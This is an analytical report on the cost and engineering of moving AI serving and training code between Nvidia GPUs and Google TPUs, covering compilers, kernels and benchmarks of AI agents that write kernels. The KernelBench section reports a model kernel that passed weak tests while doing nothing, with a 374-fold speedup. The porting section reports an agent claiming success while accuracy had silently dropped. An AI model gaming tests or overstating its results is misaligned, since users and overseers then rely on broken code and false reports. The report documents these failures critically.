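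The delay is an estimate, and the formula understates the cost of an overrun if the buyer has already signed a contract for the new chips. If the firm pays rent on them from the first day while its old system handles the workload for six months, that rent uses up four fifths of its savings, and the break-even bill rises from $50 million to $250 million. A buyer can avoid most of this by renting a few test machines first and renting the rest when the software is ready.

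Firms can estimate engineers' wages fairly well, but they easily forget the upkeep, which in the example costs $15 million over three years, more than the port. The upkeep limits what better coding tools can do for smaller buyers. If AI agents make the port ten times cheaper but leave the upkeep unchanged, the break-even bill falls only from $50 million to $32 million. A firm can avoid the upkeep by abandoning its old chips completely. This lowers the break-even bill to $20 million even without a cheaper port, but the firm then depends on one supplier again and loses the bargaining power of having two stacks.

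The number of years is uncertain because nobody knows how long a price advantage will last. Software updates have reversed rankings on InferenceX within weeks, and the old supplier may cut its price once the rival becomes a threat.

### When chips are scarce

The calculation assumes that a buyer can get as many of either chip as it wants, which has often been untrue. The French note reported that the shortage of accelerators continued in 2025, and rents for Nvidia's older chips were still rising in late November 2026.

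In a shortage, a firm may turn customers away because it has no chips to serve them. A second architecture is then valuable even if it saves nothing per token, because it lets the firm sell tokens that it could not otherwise produce. Replace the saving in the formula with the income from the extra chips, minus their cost:

net gain = C × (r − 1) × (T − d) − F − m × T

C is the yearly spending on extra chips, and r is the revenue per dollar of that spending. Anthropic earned $1.72 per dollar of compute in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, and with the costs from the example, the port pays for itself once the firm can use about $14 million of extra chips a year. The threshold is uncertain because Anthropic's figure is an average that includes chips used for research, and because the extra revenue also has to cover staff and other expenses.

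Scarcity shrinks s, because a rival with a full order book has no reason to offer a discount. Threatening to leave also achieves little when the seller can give the chips to the next customer in the queue, and it may even be risky. The OECD warns that in a shortage, dominant suppliers may use their control over who gets chips strategically, favouring their own projects or preferred partners. A buyer that fears losing its place might avoid testing a rival's chip, which is close to the conduct that the US Department of Justice was reportedly investigating.

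The OECD also points out that shortages can help challengers, since buyers who cannot get enough chips from the leader will look elsewhere. A firm that ports its software during a shortage still has the port when supply recovers. By then it has already spent the $10 million and been through the delay, so it can justify using the cheaper chip if the saving exceeds the cost of maintaining the port.

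## Engineering analysis: why code and models do not carry over between chips

Google's TPUv7 and Nvidia's B200 have very similar memory bandwidth and 16-bit arithmetic speed, according to PyTorch's *Helion on TPU*. But they reach those speeds in different ways, so an engineer cannot reuse a B200 kernel on a TPU, and a model that keeps the B200 busy may leave much of the TPU idle.

### The shape of the matrix unit

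A TPU does most of its arithmetic in a square grid of multipliers. As Ibarra and colleagues describe it, the chip loads a block of weights into the grid and holds it there while the other numbers stream through. The grid was 128 multipliers wide up to the fifth generation and is 256 wide in the sixth and seventh. When a matrix is narrower than the grid, the compiler pads it with zeros, and the multipliers that handle the zeros do no useful work.

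Attention, the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens, often involves narrow matrices. Models split this step among many "heads", each of which represents a token as a short list of numbers whose length is called the head dimension. Llama 3 8B has a head dimension of 128, which fills half of TPUv7's grid and limits its attention multiplications to 50% of the chip's rated speed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has a head dimension of 64, which lowers the limit to 25%. A GPU cuts matrices into much smaller tiles, so it loses almost no speed at a head dimension of 64.

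Idle multipliers matter most in prefill, when arithmetic limits speed. Suppose attention takes 20% of prefill time on a chip whose multiplier grid it fills completely. On a new chip with the same rated speed, where attention fills only a quarter of the grid, it takes four times as long and the whole prefill takes 1.6 times as long. If the new chip costs 40% less per hour, prefill is only 4% cheaper. In decode, the chip mostly waits for memory, so idle multipliers slow it down very little.

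Engineers can recover some of the loss by packing several narrow matrices into the grid together. This may be why Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, give both 128 and 256 in *TorchTPU* as head dimensions at which current TPUs reach peak efficiency. They often see models with a head dimension of 64 and advise developers to change it. Developers have to do this before training because the dimension sets the shape of the weights, so a firm that downloads the finished model cannot make the change.

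Padding wastes memory too. A TPU's vector unit, which handles the arithmetic outside the grid, works on rows of 128 numbers. In one attention kernel, padding took up half of the KV cache space for some models. Google's engineers rearranged the data so that tokens ran along the rows, which let the chip hold twice as much cache. This was the packing change that raised TPU throughput by 16.5% on InferenceX, though it made each token about 3% slower when few users were connected.

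### Memory size and bandwidth

Both GPUs and TPUs compute on data held in a small, fast on-chip memory, and that data must be copied from the much larger HBM. A GPU runs many small workers in parallel, and its hardware caches handle much of the copying. A TPU has a few large workers that run in sequence, and the kernel must specify when to copy each block of data. A fast TPU kernel copies the next block while it processes the current one, so its author must choose block sizes that let both fit in on-chip memory.

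A poor choice of block size can make decoding much slower. One TPU attention kernel fetched and processed the KV cache in blocks of about 16,000 tokens, which left almost no room for the next block. When engineers cut the processing block to 4,000 tokens without changing the arithmetic, decode speed on a very small Qwen model rose from 64,900 to 96,300 tokens per second.

The best way to write a kernel also depends on the length of the conversation. PyTorch's engineers compared two versions of an attention kernel for the TPU, one that loads all the keys and values into on-chip memory at the start and one that fetches them piece by piece. With 8,000 tokens, loading everything at the start was faster, at 892 trillion operations per second against 653 trillion, but with 32,000 tokens it ran out of memory. Google's newer TPU 8i has three times as much on-chip memory, so the length at which engineers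 should switch methods will change again.

Memory bandwidth affects the design of the model itself. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its KV cache, which reduces memory reads but adds arithmetic. This suits a chip with spare arithmetic capacity and scarce bandwidth, such as Nvidia's Hopper. On a chip with plenty of bandwidth and less arithmetic capacity, the same design could slow the model down.

### Number formats

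A chip multiplies quickly only in number formats for which it has circuits. TPUv7 is the first TPU with FP8 circuits. Earlier TPUs emulate FP8 in software, as does Nvidia's A100. In Patil's tests, FP8 raised the cost per token on the A100.

TPUv7 lacks 4-bit circuits. An operator can still store a model's weights in 4 bits, which halves the data the chip reads, but the chip must convert the weights to a wider format before multiplying them. Storing weights in 4 bits therefore saves time in decode, where reading data limits speed, but little or none in prefill. TPU 8i has 4-bit circuits.

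Formats with the same number of bits can also differ in layout. In Nvidia's NVFP4, every 16 numbers share a scaling factor, while in MXFP4, the format of Kimi K3's weights, every 32 do. A kernel has to unpack the numbers according to the format's layout, so engineers write separate code for each format even on a single chip. Prime Intellect's *Prime Flash MoE* (2026), a set of kernels for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has one code path for 16-bit numbers and another for an 8-bit format.

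### Google's torus and Nvidia's switches

Chips that share a model exchange partial results over networks that differ by manufacturer. Nvidia connects up to 72 GPUs through switches, so any GPU can reach any other in one hop. Google connects each TPUv7 to six neighbours in a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose opposite ends are joined. This network links up to 9,216 chips at high speed, but messages between distant chips must pass through others. In a group of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the longest route takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops.

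Small inefficiencies in these exchanges add up. When DeepSeek-V3 ran on TPUs, the software collected two short lists from all the chips in two separate exchanges before the experts could run. Google merged the exchanges and saved about 80 microseconds in each of the model's 58 layers with experts, or about 4.64 milliseconds per token. At 100 tokens per second, a user gets one every 10 milliseconds, so a delay of that size would take up almost half the time available.

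More hops do not always mean more delay. Ibarra and colleagues say that their forthcoming tests often show the torus to be faster than Nvidia's switches for small messages. Porting is still difficult because engineers tune the exchanges between chips to one network. Even a move from Google's TPUv7 to its TPU 8i will probably require redoing some of that tuning. TPU 8i replaces the torus with a design called Boardfly, which cuts the longest route among about 1,000 chips from 16 hops to 7.

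### The compiler

The same PyTorch model passes through different software on each chip. On Nvidia's GPUs, PyTorch's compiler generates kernels in a language called Triton. On a TPU, Google's XLA compiler does most of the compilation.

In *From JAX to VLIW*, Patrick Toulme rented a TPU for under a dollar and traced how XLA compiled a small calculation resembling attention. The compiler applied 71 rounds of changes and merged about 25 operations into 6. It replaced a division by 64 with a faster multiplication by 0.015625. It also scheduled the second weight matrix to load from HBM while the chip was still running the earlier steps. Toulme argues that this level of optimisation would take a kernel expert on a GPU.

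XLA works best when the size of every matrix is known in advance, but requests vary. The TPU software therefore prepares programs for a few fixed sizes and pads each batch up to the next one. Sizes suited to hundreds of users waste computation on padding when there are only a few dozen. In a test of Qwen3.5 with 64 simultaneous requests, throughput rose by 8% after engineers matched some of these sizes to the number of active requests.

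Compilers also miss some optimisations. PyTorch's tuned attention kernel ran 4.48 times as fast on a TPU as the version that XLA produced. But for RMS normalisation, a simple rescaling step, the tuned kernel took 47% longer than XLA's. In *A Debugging Journey into XLA, TPUs, and JAX*, jeffcarp's hand-written kernel for an ordinary matrix multiplication took 26.2 milliseconds, compared with 7.9 for the compiled code. Hand-written kernels are mainly useful for irregular work, and serving a mixture-of-experts model involves a great deal of it.

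### One operation on two chips

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the chip multiplies different groups of tokens by different experts' weights, an operation called grouped matrix multiplication. Suppose 120 tokens reach a layer with four experts, each token uses one expert, and the groups contain 50, 40, 20 and 10 tokens. The chip must sort the tokens into groups, multiply each group by its expert's weights, and put the results back in order. The easiest method pads every group to 50 tokens. The chip then processes 200 rows, of which 80 are padding, so 40% of the arithmetic is wasted. *Optimizing with Pallas kernels*, from Google's open-source model library MaxText, recommends a special kernel that works only on the tokens each expert has received.

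On a TPU, engineers write such kernels in Pallas, an extension of JAX that Google introduced around 2023. The weights stay in the grid while the tokens stream past, so loading an expert for a group of ten tokens is hardly worth the time. Google's kernel hides this delay by fetching the next experts' weights while the grid is still working on the current ones. TPUs also have separate units, called SparseCores, for irregular memory access. Google moved the sorting to these units, leaving the main cores free to multiply.

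LMSYS's *Optimizing Ling-2.6-1T on TPU with SGLang-JAX* (2026) describes a further step, merging the sorting, the multiplication and the return of the results into one Pallas kernel so that data moves between chips while the grids compute. This cut the mixture-of-experts step in prefill from 5.16 to 2.42 milliseconds.

A fast kernel for Nvidia's Blackwell looks very different, and little of what an engineer learns by writing one applies to a TPU. In *Grouped GEMM for Imbalanced Experts on Blackwell*, Jain started with a version that ran at 21 trillion operations per second on a B300, and reached 440 trillion by moving the arithmetic to the GPU's matrix units, called tensor cores, and using dedicated hardware to copy the data. Jain then adopted the tensor-core instructions that Nvidia introduced with Blackwell. GPU threads also have to signal when data is ready, and Hazy Research's *ThunderKittens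 2.0* (2026) reports that a few badly placed signals reduced one kernel's performance by more than 10%.

Toulme counts 282 lines of Pallas for a TPU against about 4 million lines of generated CUDA for Blackwell. This ratio of roughly 14,000 to one greatly overstates the difference in labour. *TrtLLMGen MoE Kernels in FlashInfer* explains that an Nvidia program generates the CUDA code and that most of the lines are variants of the same kernels. Pallas code is short partly because Google's compiler fills in the details. A fair comparison would count the compiler on one side and Nvidia's generator on the other.

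Short kernels are possible on Nvidia's chips as well. JAX's *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell* begins with a Pallas kernel of about 50 lines that achieves half the utilisation of Nvidia's library. It then adds features specific to Blackwell to close the gap. Pallas has different commands for Nvidia's threads and memories than for the TPU's, so a kernel for one would need rewriting for the other even though both are written in Pallas.

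Moving between two generations of Nvidia chips can also require a rewrite. Stuart Sul describes how Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, upgraded from H100s to B200s for training. Its engineers rebuilt the mixture-of-experts layer from scratch over several weeks and made it 3.5 times as fast.

### Models shaped for a chip

An engineer can rewrite a kernel for a new chip but cannot change the shape of a trained model. In the Sequoia interview, Dylan Patel said that DeepSeek chose the shapes of V3's experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that DeepSeek's models run badly on TPUs. Consistent with this, DeepSeek's attention design uses vectors of 192 numbers (128 plus 64), which would fill only three quarters of a 256-wide grid. Patel added that Google fits Gemini to its own chips in the same way, and that models fitted this way run poorly even on the previous generation of chips.

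Patel also thinks OpenAI's and Anthropic's model designs are diverging. OpenAI's models are sparser, meaning each token uses a smaller share of the weights, while Anthropic's are denser. Patel thinks TPUs could be a terrible choice for OpenAI's models, and GPUs a terrible choice for training Anthropic's and Google's. Patel cites the size of the matrix unit, the structure of the attention and the experts, and the network. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its designs, so outsiders cannot check how large the difference is.

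On this view, CUDA is only part of the reason for Nvidia's position. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese developers design their open-weight models for GPUs, so a company that sells access to those models can run them best on Nvidia's chips, even if it has no interest in writing CUDA. If Google released equally popular models designed for TPUs, Patel expects that many of their users would rent TPUs instead.

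Later results support only a weaker version of this claim. TPUv7 was competitive in the November benchmarks on Muse Spark Open and Qwen3.5, both from developers that design for GPUs, so a model's origin does not by itself determine how well it runs on another chip once specialists have tuned the software. But none of the four models in those benchmarks came from DeepSeek.

### The case for tuning to one chip

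Toulme accepts that Google's compiler gives ordinary code a much better start on a TPU than a GPU programmer would get. But peak performance often still depends on someone who knows the hardware. The standard example is FlashAttention, which researchers devised by hand because no compiler had found it. A general tool can apply a known trick to new code, but someone has to discover the trick first by studying where a particular chip wastes time.

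Patel argues that doubling the efficiency of the model, the software and the chip separately gives an eightfold gain, but designing all three together can give a hundredfold one. The hundredfold figure is an illustration, not a measurement. Patel reasons that each layer limits the others. For example, a chip with 4-bit circuits is of little use to a model that loses accuracy in 4 bits, and a large matrix grid is of little use to a model with narrow attention heads. A developer that wants its model to run equally well on every chip must give up some of these joint gains.

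### The case for building on CUDA

In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Huang defends CUDA on the cost of building software as well as its speed. Several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use and every major cloud offers them, so a developer's work can run in as many places as possible. The software beneath the developer's code has also had years of use, so when something fails, the fault is more likely to be in the new code, which makes it quicker to find.

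Huang also expects model designs to keep changing. Matrix multiplication is only part of the work, and researchers may want a new attention mechanism or a model that mixes two ways of generating text. He argues that a generally programmable chip lets them try such ideas sooner. Qwen3.5 supports his argument to some extent. Part of the model replaces attention with a recurrent calculation, which keeps a running summary of the conversation, and Google's engineers had to write new TPU kernels for it and improve them repeatedly.

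Dwarkesh Patel objected that 60% of Nvidia's revenue comes from five large cloud companies, which can afford to write their own kernels. Huang answered that most of those companies' Nvidia chips serve outside customers, who choose Nvidia because their software already runs there. When Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip, Huang replied, "A lot of work has to go into it to change."

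One of Huang's own points weakens the case. He compared GPUs to racing cars that anyone can drive at a moderate speed but few can push to the limit, and said that Nvidia's engineers often make an AI lab's software two or three times as fast. If that is right, CUDA code still needs tuning, and Nvidia does much of it for its biggest customers, who pay for it in the price of the chips. The installed base is also less useful to a developer who needs top speed, because a kernel that uses Blackwell's special instructions can't run on the millions of older GPUs.

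### The case for shared layers

Modular (2025), which created the Mojo programming language, points out that PyTorch has thousands of operations and that nobody can write a kernel by hand for each one on every new chip. Several projects therefore let developers write code once and have a compiler or library adapt it to each chip.

According to maderix, in *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, programmers who write kernels in Triton describe what happens to blocks of data, and the compiler assigns the work to threads and organises the memory traffic. Mojo is a full programming language that resembles Python. Chen and Dakkak (2025), in *Mojo GPU Compilation*, say that Modular writes all its kernels for Nvidia, AMD and Apple GPUs in Mojo, without the chip makers' toolkits. A Mojo kernel has separate parts for moving data, coordinating the stages and doing the arithmetic, so an engineer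 can replace one part for a new chip and keep the rest. Modular built a convolution kernel by adding about 130 lines to its matrix-multiplication code.

These tools mostly connect GPUs, which resemble one another. In *Structured Mojo Kernels Part 4*, Riccardi (2026) concedes that "write once, run everywhere" code has usually run slowly everywhere, and says that Triton's performance drops on chips from other makers. Riccardi works for Modular and so has a reason to find fault with Triton. Controlled tests of Mojo are more independent evidence.

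TorchTPU is Google's attempt to bridge the wider gap between GPUs and TPUs. It aims to let developers run a PyTorch program on TPUs by changing only one setting to "tpu". The software can run operations one at a time, which makes errors easier to find, or combine them as they arrive, which Basile and colleagues say is 50% to more than 100% faster. For the highest speed, it compiles the whole model with XLA. Developers can still add Pallas kernels where they need them.

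The serving engine vLLM shows why Google thought a new layer was necessary. Its first TPU version collected PyTorch operations into batches for XLA to compile. The second translated PyTorch models into JAX, which let vLLM reuse Google's mature kernels but caused many problems at the boundary between the two frameworks. With TorchTPU, vLLM can treat a TPU as an ordinary PyTorch device and keep most of the code it already uses for GPUs. This version still uses the Pallas kernels, and Ibarra and colleagues expect most of them to transfer with small changes.

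Basile and colleagues, writing for Google, acknowledge that "portability doesn't eliminate hardware realities." They advise developers to get a model working first and then redesign whatever runs slowly. A firm with modest traffic may need only the first step.

### The size of the last gain, and who pays for it

All three camps agree that the fastest code is specific to one chip and that ordinary code can run on several. They disagree about how much faster the chip-specific code is. Dwarkesh Patel spoke of cloud companies writing kernels for the "last 5%", while Huang put the gain from Nvidia's tuning at 50% to 200%.

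Both figures have support, depending on what people measure. A faster kernel speeds up only its own part of the work. When engineers made one of Qwen3.5's recurrent kernels about 20% faster on TPUv7, total throughput rose by only 0.8% on long prompts and 3.8% on long answers. Cursor's mixture-of-experts layer accounted for 53% of the forward pass, the stage of training in which the model computes its output. If the 3.5-fold gain applied fully there, the whole pass became about 1.6 times as fast.

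Work on a whole system tends to bring larger gains, because engineers fix many bottlenecks. Liang, Goel and Singh report up to 48% more throughput on TPUv7 in *Inside the optimization of Mistral 3 large inference on Ironwood*. In *Chasing Speed of Light on TPU v6e*, Sail Research describes raising the share of the chip's rated arithmetic speed that went into useful work from 32% to 63% while serving Gemma 4 31B, a model from Google, which also designs the TPU.

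| Work | Chip | Gain in one part | Gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned kernels in place of XLA's (PyTorch) | TPU | 12% on average over 16 kernels; 4.48 times as fast on attention | not stated |
| Faster recurrent kernel for Qwen3.5 (Ibarra and colleagues) | TPUv7 | about 20% | 0.8% to 3.8% |
| New mixture-of-experts layer (Sul) | Nvidia B200 | 3.5 times as fast | about 1.6 times as fast in the forward pass, by calculation |
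| Tuning Mistral 3 Large (Liang and colleagues) | TPUv7 | | up to 48% |
| Tuning Gemma 4 31B (Sail Research) | TPU v6e | | about twice the useful arithmetic |

The 12% average is the best guide for a model made up of standard operations. Large language models spend much of their time on attention and grouped multiplication, where the gaps are widest, so a firm that uses a general compiler for them could lose far more than 5%.

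Whether that loss justifies paying an engineer depends on how much a firm spends on serving. A 5% gain is worth $50 million a year to a firm that spends $1 billion, and $250,000 to one that spends $5 million. The smaller firm's gain would cover half the $500,000 a year assumed for an engineer in the break-even example. Doubling the speed would save that firm $2.5 million a year, enough to pay for five engineers. If Dwarkesh Patel's figure is right, small firms can use the shared layers and ignore the loss, but if Huang's is right, they need somebody to do the tuning for them.

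Nvidia, Google and the companies behind vLLM and SGLang usually pay engineers to tune popular open-weight models, and recover the cost through chip sales, cloud rents or their own services. Sail Research chose the TPU for Gemma because specialised chips are often much cheaper per unit of performance. It had to do the tuning itself because the TPU, unlike Nvidia's and AMD's chips, did not come with highly tuned code for the common serving engines.

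A firm with its own unusual model has a harder time, because chip makers have little reason to tune it. The difficulty depends on which parts of the model are new. Google says that its finished TPU kernels for attention and grouped multiplication move to new models with "near-zero engineering friction", and that its engineers could concentrate on the novel components of Qwen3.5. Google's *MaxKernel* also concedes that writing kernels takes deep expertise and a lot of time, and Google is developing AI agents to do it.

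Better tools will not change a model's shape, so whoever trains the model bears part of the cost of portability. GPUs run a wide range of shapes at close to full speed, while TPUs need particular shapes to do so. A developer that wants to be able to use both can choose a head dimension of 128 or 256 before training. This gives up the slightly cheaper attention that a head dimension of 64 would allow on GPUs, so it is worthwhile only if being able to switch saves more.

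## Controlled tests: moving code from one chip to another

Researchers measure how often code breaks or slows down on a new chip by running the same code on two chips and counting the failures. Engineering analysis explains why these problems can happen, but not how often they do.

### Functions from three frameworks on a GPU and a TPU

Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, made what they believe was the first such count. They tested individual functions, such as sorting a list or computing a convolution, from PyTorch, JAX and Google's older framework TensorFlow. From each framework they chose the 20 functions that appear most often in public Python code, plus five random functions from each tenth of the popularity ranking. They ran the framework's own tests for each function on an Nvidia T4 GPU and on a third-generation TPU.

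| Framework | Functions tested | Failed at least one test on the GPU | Failed at least one test on the TPU | Ran slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 65 | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 63 | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 63 | 2% | 3% | 8% |

The last column covers only tests that ran on both chips. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones, and 46% of PyTorch's 20 most-used functions failed on the TPU.

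More than 60% of the failures in TensorFlow and JAX occurred because nobody had written the necessary kernel. In PyTorch, over 30% involved a number type the device did not support. About a fifth of the PyTorch and TensorFlow failures on the TPU occurred because the chip's 16-bit format rounds more coarsely than the tests allowed.

Over 81% of the PyTorch functions took more than ten times as long on the TPU, and one sorting function went from 0.16 milliseconds to 948. Mince and colleagues attribute part of the delay to slow data transfers and to recompiling whenever a matrix changes size. These ratios therefore overstate the slowdown for a running service, which can compile its programs once, run them for weeks, and spread the compile time over millions of requests.

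JAX ran on the same TPU with almost no failures, and 92% of its functions were faster there than on the GPU, so the framework affected the results more than the chip did. Google built JAX around the XLA compiler, while PyTorch got TPU support later through a separate library, PyTorch/XLA.

Mince and colleagues used PyTorch 1.12, and the frameworks have changed a great deal since then. Google has now replaced PyTorch/XLA with TorchTPU. It is also using AI agents to move its own TensorFlow models to JAX, and *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) reports that the agents work 6.4 to 8 times as fast as engineers. The 44% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a PyTorch user would find on a TPU today.

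### Mojo against CUDA and HIP

Portable languages are meant to spare engineers the rewriting. Godoy, Melnichenko and colleagues (2025), most of them from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, tested this in *Mojo*, a paper on Modular's language of the same name. They wrote four scientific programs once in Mojo, ran them on Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300A, and compared their speed with versions in CUDA and in HIP, AMD's equivalent. In the table, 100% means that Mojo was as fast as the chip maker's own language.

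| Program | What limits its speed | H100, against CUDA | MI300A, against HIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point stencil (diffusion) | Memory | 82–87% | 100% |
| BabelStream, four simple array operations | Memory | 101–102% | 100% |
| BabelStream, dot product | Memory | 78% | 100% |
| miniBUDE (drug docking) | Arithmetic | 59–82% | 38% |
| Hartree–Fock (quantum chemistry), up to 256 atoms | Arithmetic and shared updates | 233–252% | under 1% |
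| Hartree–Fock, 1,024 atoms | Arithmetic and shared updates | 2% | no result |

Mojo did well on programs limited by memory speed and badly on those limited by arithmetic speed. It had no "fast-math" option, which the CUDA and HIP versions of miniBUDE could use to gain speed by giving up some exactness. In Hartree–Fock, many threads update the same numbers, and on AMD's chip a run with 256 atoms took 25 seconds in Mojo and 0.18 in HIP. Mojo's average Hartree–Fock score across both chips is 0.92, but as Godoy and colleagues point out, this is misleadingly high because a large win on Nvidia offsets the very large loss on AMD.

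If the pattern held for language models, code in a portable language would lose little performance in decode and more in prefill. But none of these programs is an AI kernel, and Mojo's support for AMD's chips was a few months old at the time. According to maderix, Mojo has since reached a 1.0 beta, in May 2026, and in June the chip company Qualcomm agreed to buy Modular for $3.9 billion in shares.

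### KernelBench and the problem of the baseline

Since 2025, most tests have been of AI systems that write the kernels themselves. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) set the standard task, in which a model receives PyTorch code and must write a faster version that gives the same output. Its 250 tasks cover 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete model designs. A kernel counts as correct if its output matches PyTorch's on five random inputs.

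The best models of early 2025 beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks, and even the reasoning models got about half of their kernels wrong. When models could see their compiler errors and timings and try again, the best success rates rose from 12% to 43% on the first level, from 36% to 72% on the second and from 12% to 18% on the third.

Scores rose quickly after that. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that a system called CUDA Agent wrote correct kernels for 86% of tasks, with an average speed 3.09 times PyTorch's. A few very large gains can distort such averages. In a comparison in *LLM4LLM* (2026), they raise the KernelBlaster system's arithmetic mean speedup on the H100 to 10.2, while its geometric mean is only 2.6.

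Some of the gains were not real. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Stanford (2026) found that GPT-5.5's kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, returned its input unchanged. All the test inputs were positive, so the kernel passed and scored a 374-fold speedup. The researchers added hidden tests with negative, very small and larger inputs. They also turned on TF32, a PyTorch setting that sends 32-bit matrix multiplications to the GPU's fast matrix units. Earlier tests had left it off, although turning it on takes one line of code.

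With both changes, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels on an Nvidia H200 fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times. GPT-5.5 was the best of seven models, each given five attempts per task and no feedback. It wrote a correct kernel for about 98% of tasks, compared with 88% for Claude Opus 4.8, so by mid-2026 writing a correct kernel was much easier than writing a fast one. GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch's in 28% of cases, which would leave a server less room for users' KV caches.

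The result is less discouraging for serving, because TF32 matters only for 32-bit numbers and operators serve models in 16 bits or fewer. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in a 16-bit format, for which PyTorch already uses the fast units, GPT-5.5's code ran 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch's on the sequences of operations. The gain came from merging several operations into one kernel. PyTorch's compiler also merges operations, but they left it off.

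Automatic checks also miss kernels that gain speed by lowering the precision of the arithmetic. *CuTeGen* (2026), which presents another kernel-writing system, excluded such gains after a manual review of every kernel.

### Kernels for other makers' chips

KernelBench runs on Nvidia's chips, which have the most public code to learn from. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao et al., 2026) tested AI systems on writing Triton kernels for the same 110 PyTorch operations on six platforms: Nvidia, the Chinese makers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two unnamed companies. The systems had 30 minutes per operation. The table gives the share of operations with a correct kernel, and the average speed of the correct kernels relative to the platform's existing PyTorch kernels.

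| Platform | Claude Code with Opus 4.6: correct | Speed | AutoKernel with GLM-5.0: correct | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 92% | 0.86 | 87% | 1.00 |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% | 1.01 |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% | 0.99 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% | 1.01 |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% | 0.82 |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% | 1.00 |

Claude Code kept its accuracy nearly everywhere, though on Platform A its kernels ran at less than a fifth of the speed of the existing ones. AutoKernel, which specialises in kernels, did well on Nvidia but lost much of its accuracy elsewhere. Some of the failures came from the platforms' software. Moore Threads' compiler repeatedly rejected code that mixed two integer types, and Iluvatar's sometimes hung or crashed.

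Claude Code also needed 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens and up to twice as much time to do the same work on other chips as on Nvidia's. The cost in dollars was still small. In the tests on Nvidia's chips, specialised agents used about 5 million tokens for each correct kernel, which comes to about $7 at the study's average price of $1.33 per million tokens (about $20,000 for 15 billion tokens).

The operations that matter most for serving were the hardest. Zang and colleagues also tested 50 operations for which vLLM has its own CUDA kernels. The models saw a description of each operation but not its code, and had to reproduce it in Triton on an Nvidia A100. The best system got 68% of them right, compared with 92% of the ordinary PyTorch operations. Four strong combinations of agent and model all failed on the same 13 operations, including attention over vLLM's block-based KV cache and parts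 of the mixture-of-experts step.

Results were even worse on chips with new instruction sets. maderix cites a March 2026 benchmark, KernelCraft, in which GPT-5.2 solved 56% of the basic operations and almost none of the larger blocks. The agents' code ran 2.5 times as fast as a compiler's, while code by human experts ran 20 times as fast. Good documentation tripled the success rate.

### Ten projects moved to a TPU

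Porting a project involves libraries, data loading and undocumented settings as well as kernels. Sun and colleagues asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, to move ten PyTorch research projects from Nvidia GPUs to Google's TPU v5e. The projects trained or adapted AI models. For comparison, the researchers ran the original code on an Nvidia L4, a small GPU.

Eight of the ten ports met the researchers' standard. A port met it if the original paper's main claim still held, or if the TPU matched the GPU when the original code already missed the claim. Tokens cost $2 to $23 per project, and ports needed an average of 2.4 human interventions each. Of 70 attempts to run the code, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. Most often, the program ran but recompiled repeatedly, which made it very slow.

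The most worrying case was a project that the agent moved to four TPU chips. The program finished without errors and the agent reported success, but the model's accuracy had dropped from 86.53% to 84.89%. The training library had limited the size of each update before averaging across the chips instead of after. A team would have noticed the drop only by comparing the result with a run on the original GPU. Few teams could have relied on existing tests, since only 7 of the 148 projects that Sun and colleagues collected had any.

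Even successful ports did not always save money. A complete training run on the TPU cost between 0.47 and 3.6 times as much as on the GPU, before counting failed attempts and checks. The software also made a large difference. With TorchTPU in place of PyTorch/XLA, one project trained 1.86 times as fast on the TPU as on the GPU and cost 25% less. These figures imply that the TPU machine cost about 40% more per hour.

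The ten projects were probably easier to port than average, because Sun and colleagues drew them from 67 that had no obvious obstacle. All of them were training jobs, so the test did not cover the batching, KV cache and response-time targets that a serving system adds.

### The argument that agents will remove the cost of porting

The argument that porting is cheap starts from the small number of operations a language model needs. maderix lists matrix multiplication, softmax, normalisation, attention and a handful of activation functions. If agents can write all of these for a new chip in a few days, a buyer no longer needs a team of rare specialists.

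The strongest support comes from Meta. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes agents that write kernels for Meta's ad-ranking models on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and on its own MTIA chip. The agents take hours to write a kernel for one kind of chip, which used to take an expert two to eight weeks. At $500,000 a year, that much of an expert's time costs between $19,000 and $77,000, compared with a few dollars for a simple kernel in the tests by Zang and colleagues. Meta's agents produced correct kernels for all 160 operations they tried on three kinds of chip. Some ran faster than PyTorch's, and the best ran 17 times as fast.

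Meta also reports that a single missing kernel can slow a model's responses. Its advertising models prepare their input with over 200 small operations. If just one has no kernel on the accelerator, Meta has to do the preparation on separate ordinary servers. In one case, that raised the delay for the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds. Agents are well suited to writing missing kernels, because having them matters more than making them fast.

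One reply is that someone still has to check the work. maderix imagines a firm with five model designs, four kinds of chip, three number formats and four ranges of batch size, which makes 240 combinations. At $7 each, agents could write a kernel for every combination for about $1,700. The firm would then have to test each kernel for accuracy and speed, and test it again whenever a driver changed. A wrong kernel may show up only as slightly worse answers from the model. maderix therefore expects agents to work through compilers, which can verify that some rearrangements of the code leave the result unchanged. Testing will get cheaper too, because it does not need human labour at every step, but the accuracy loss on four TPU chips shows that an agent's own report of success cannot replace testing.

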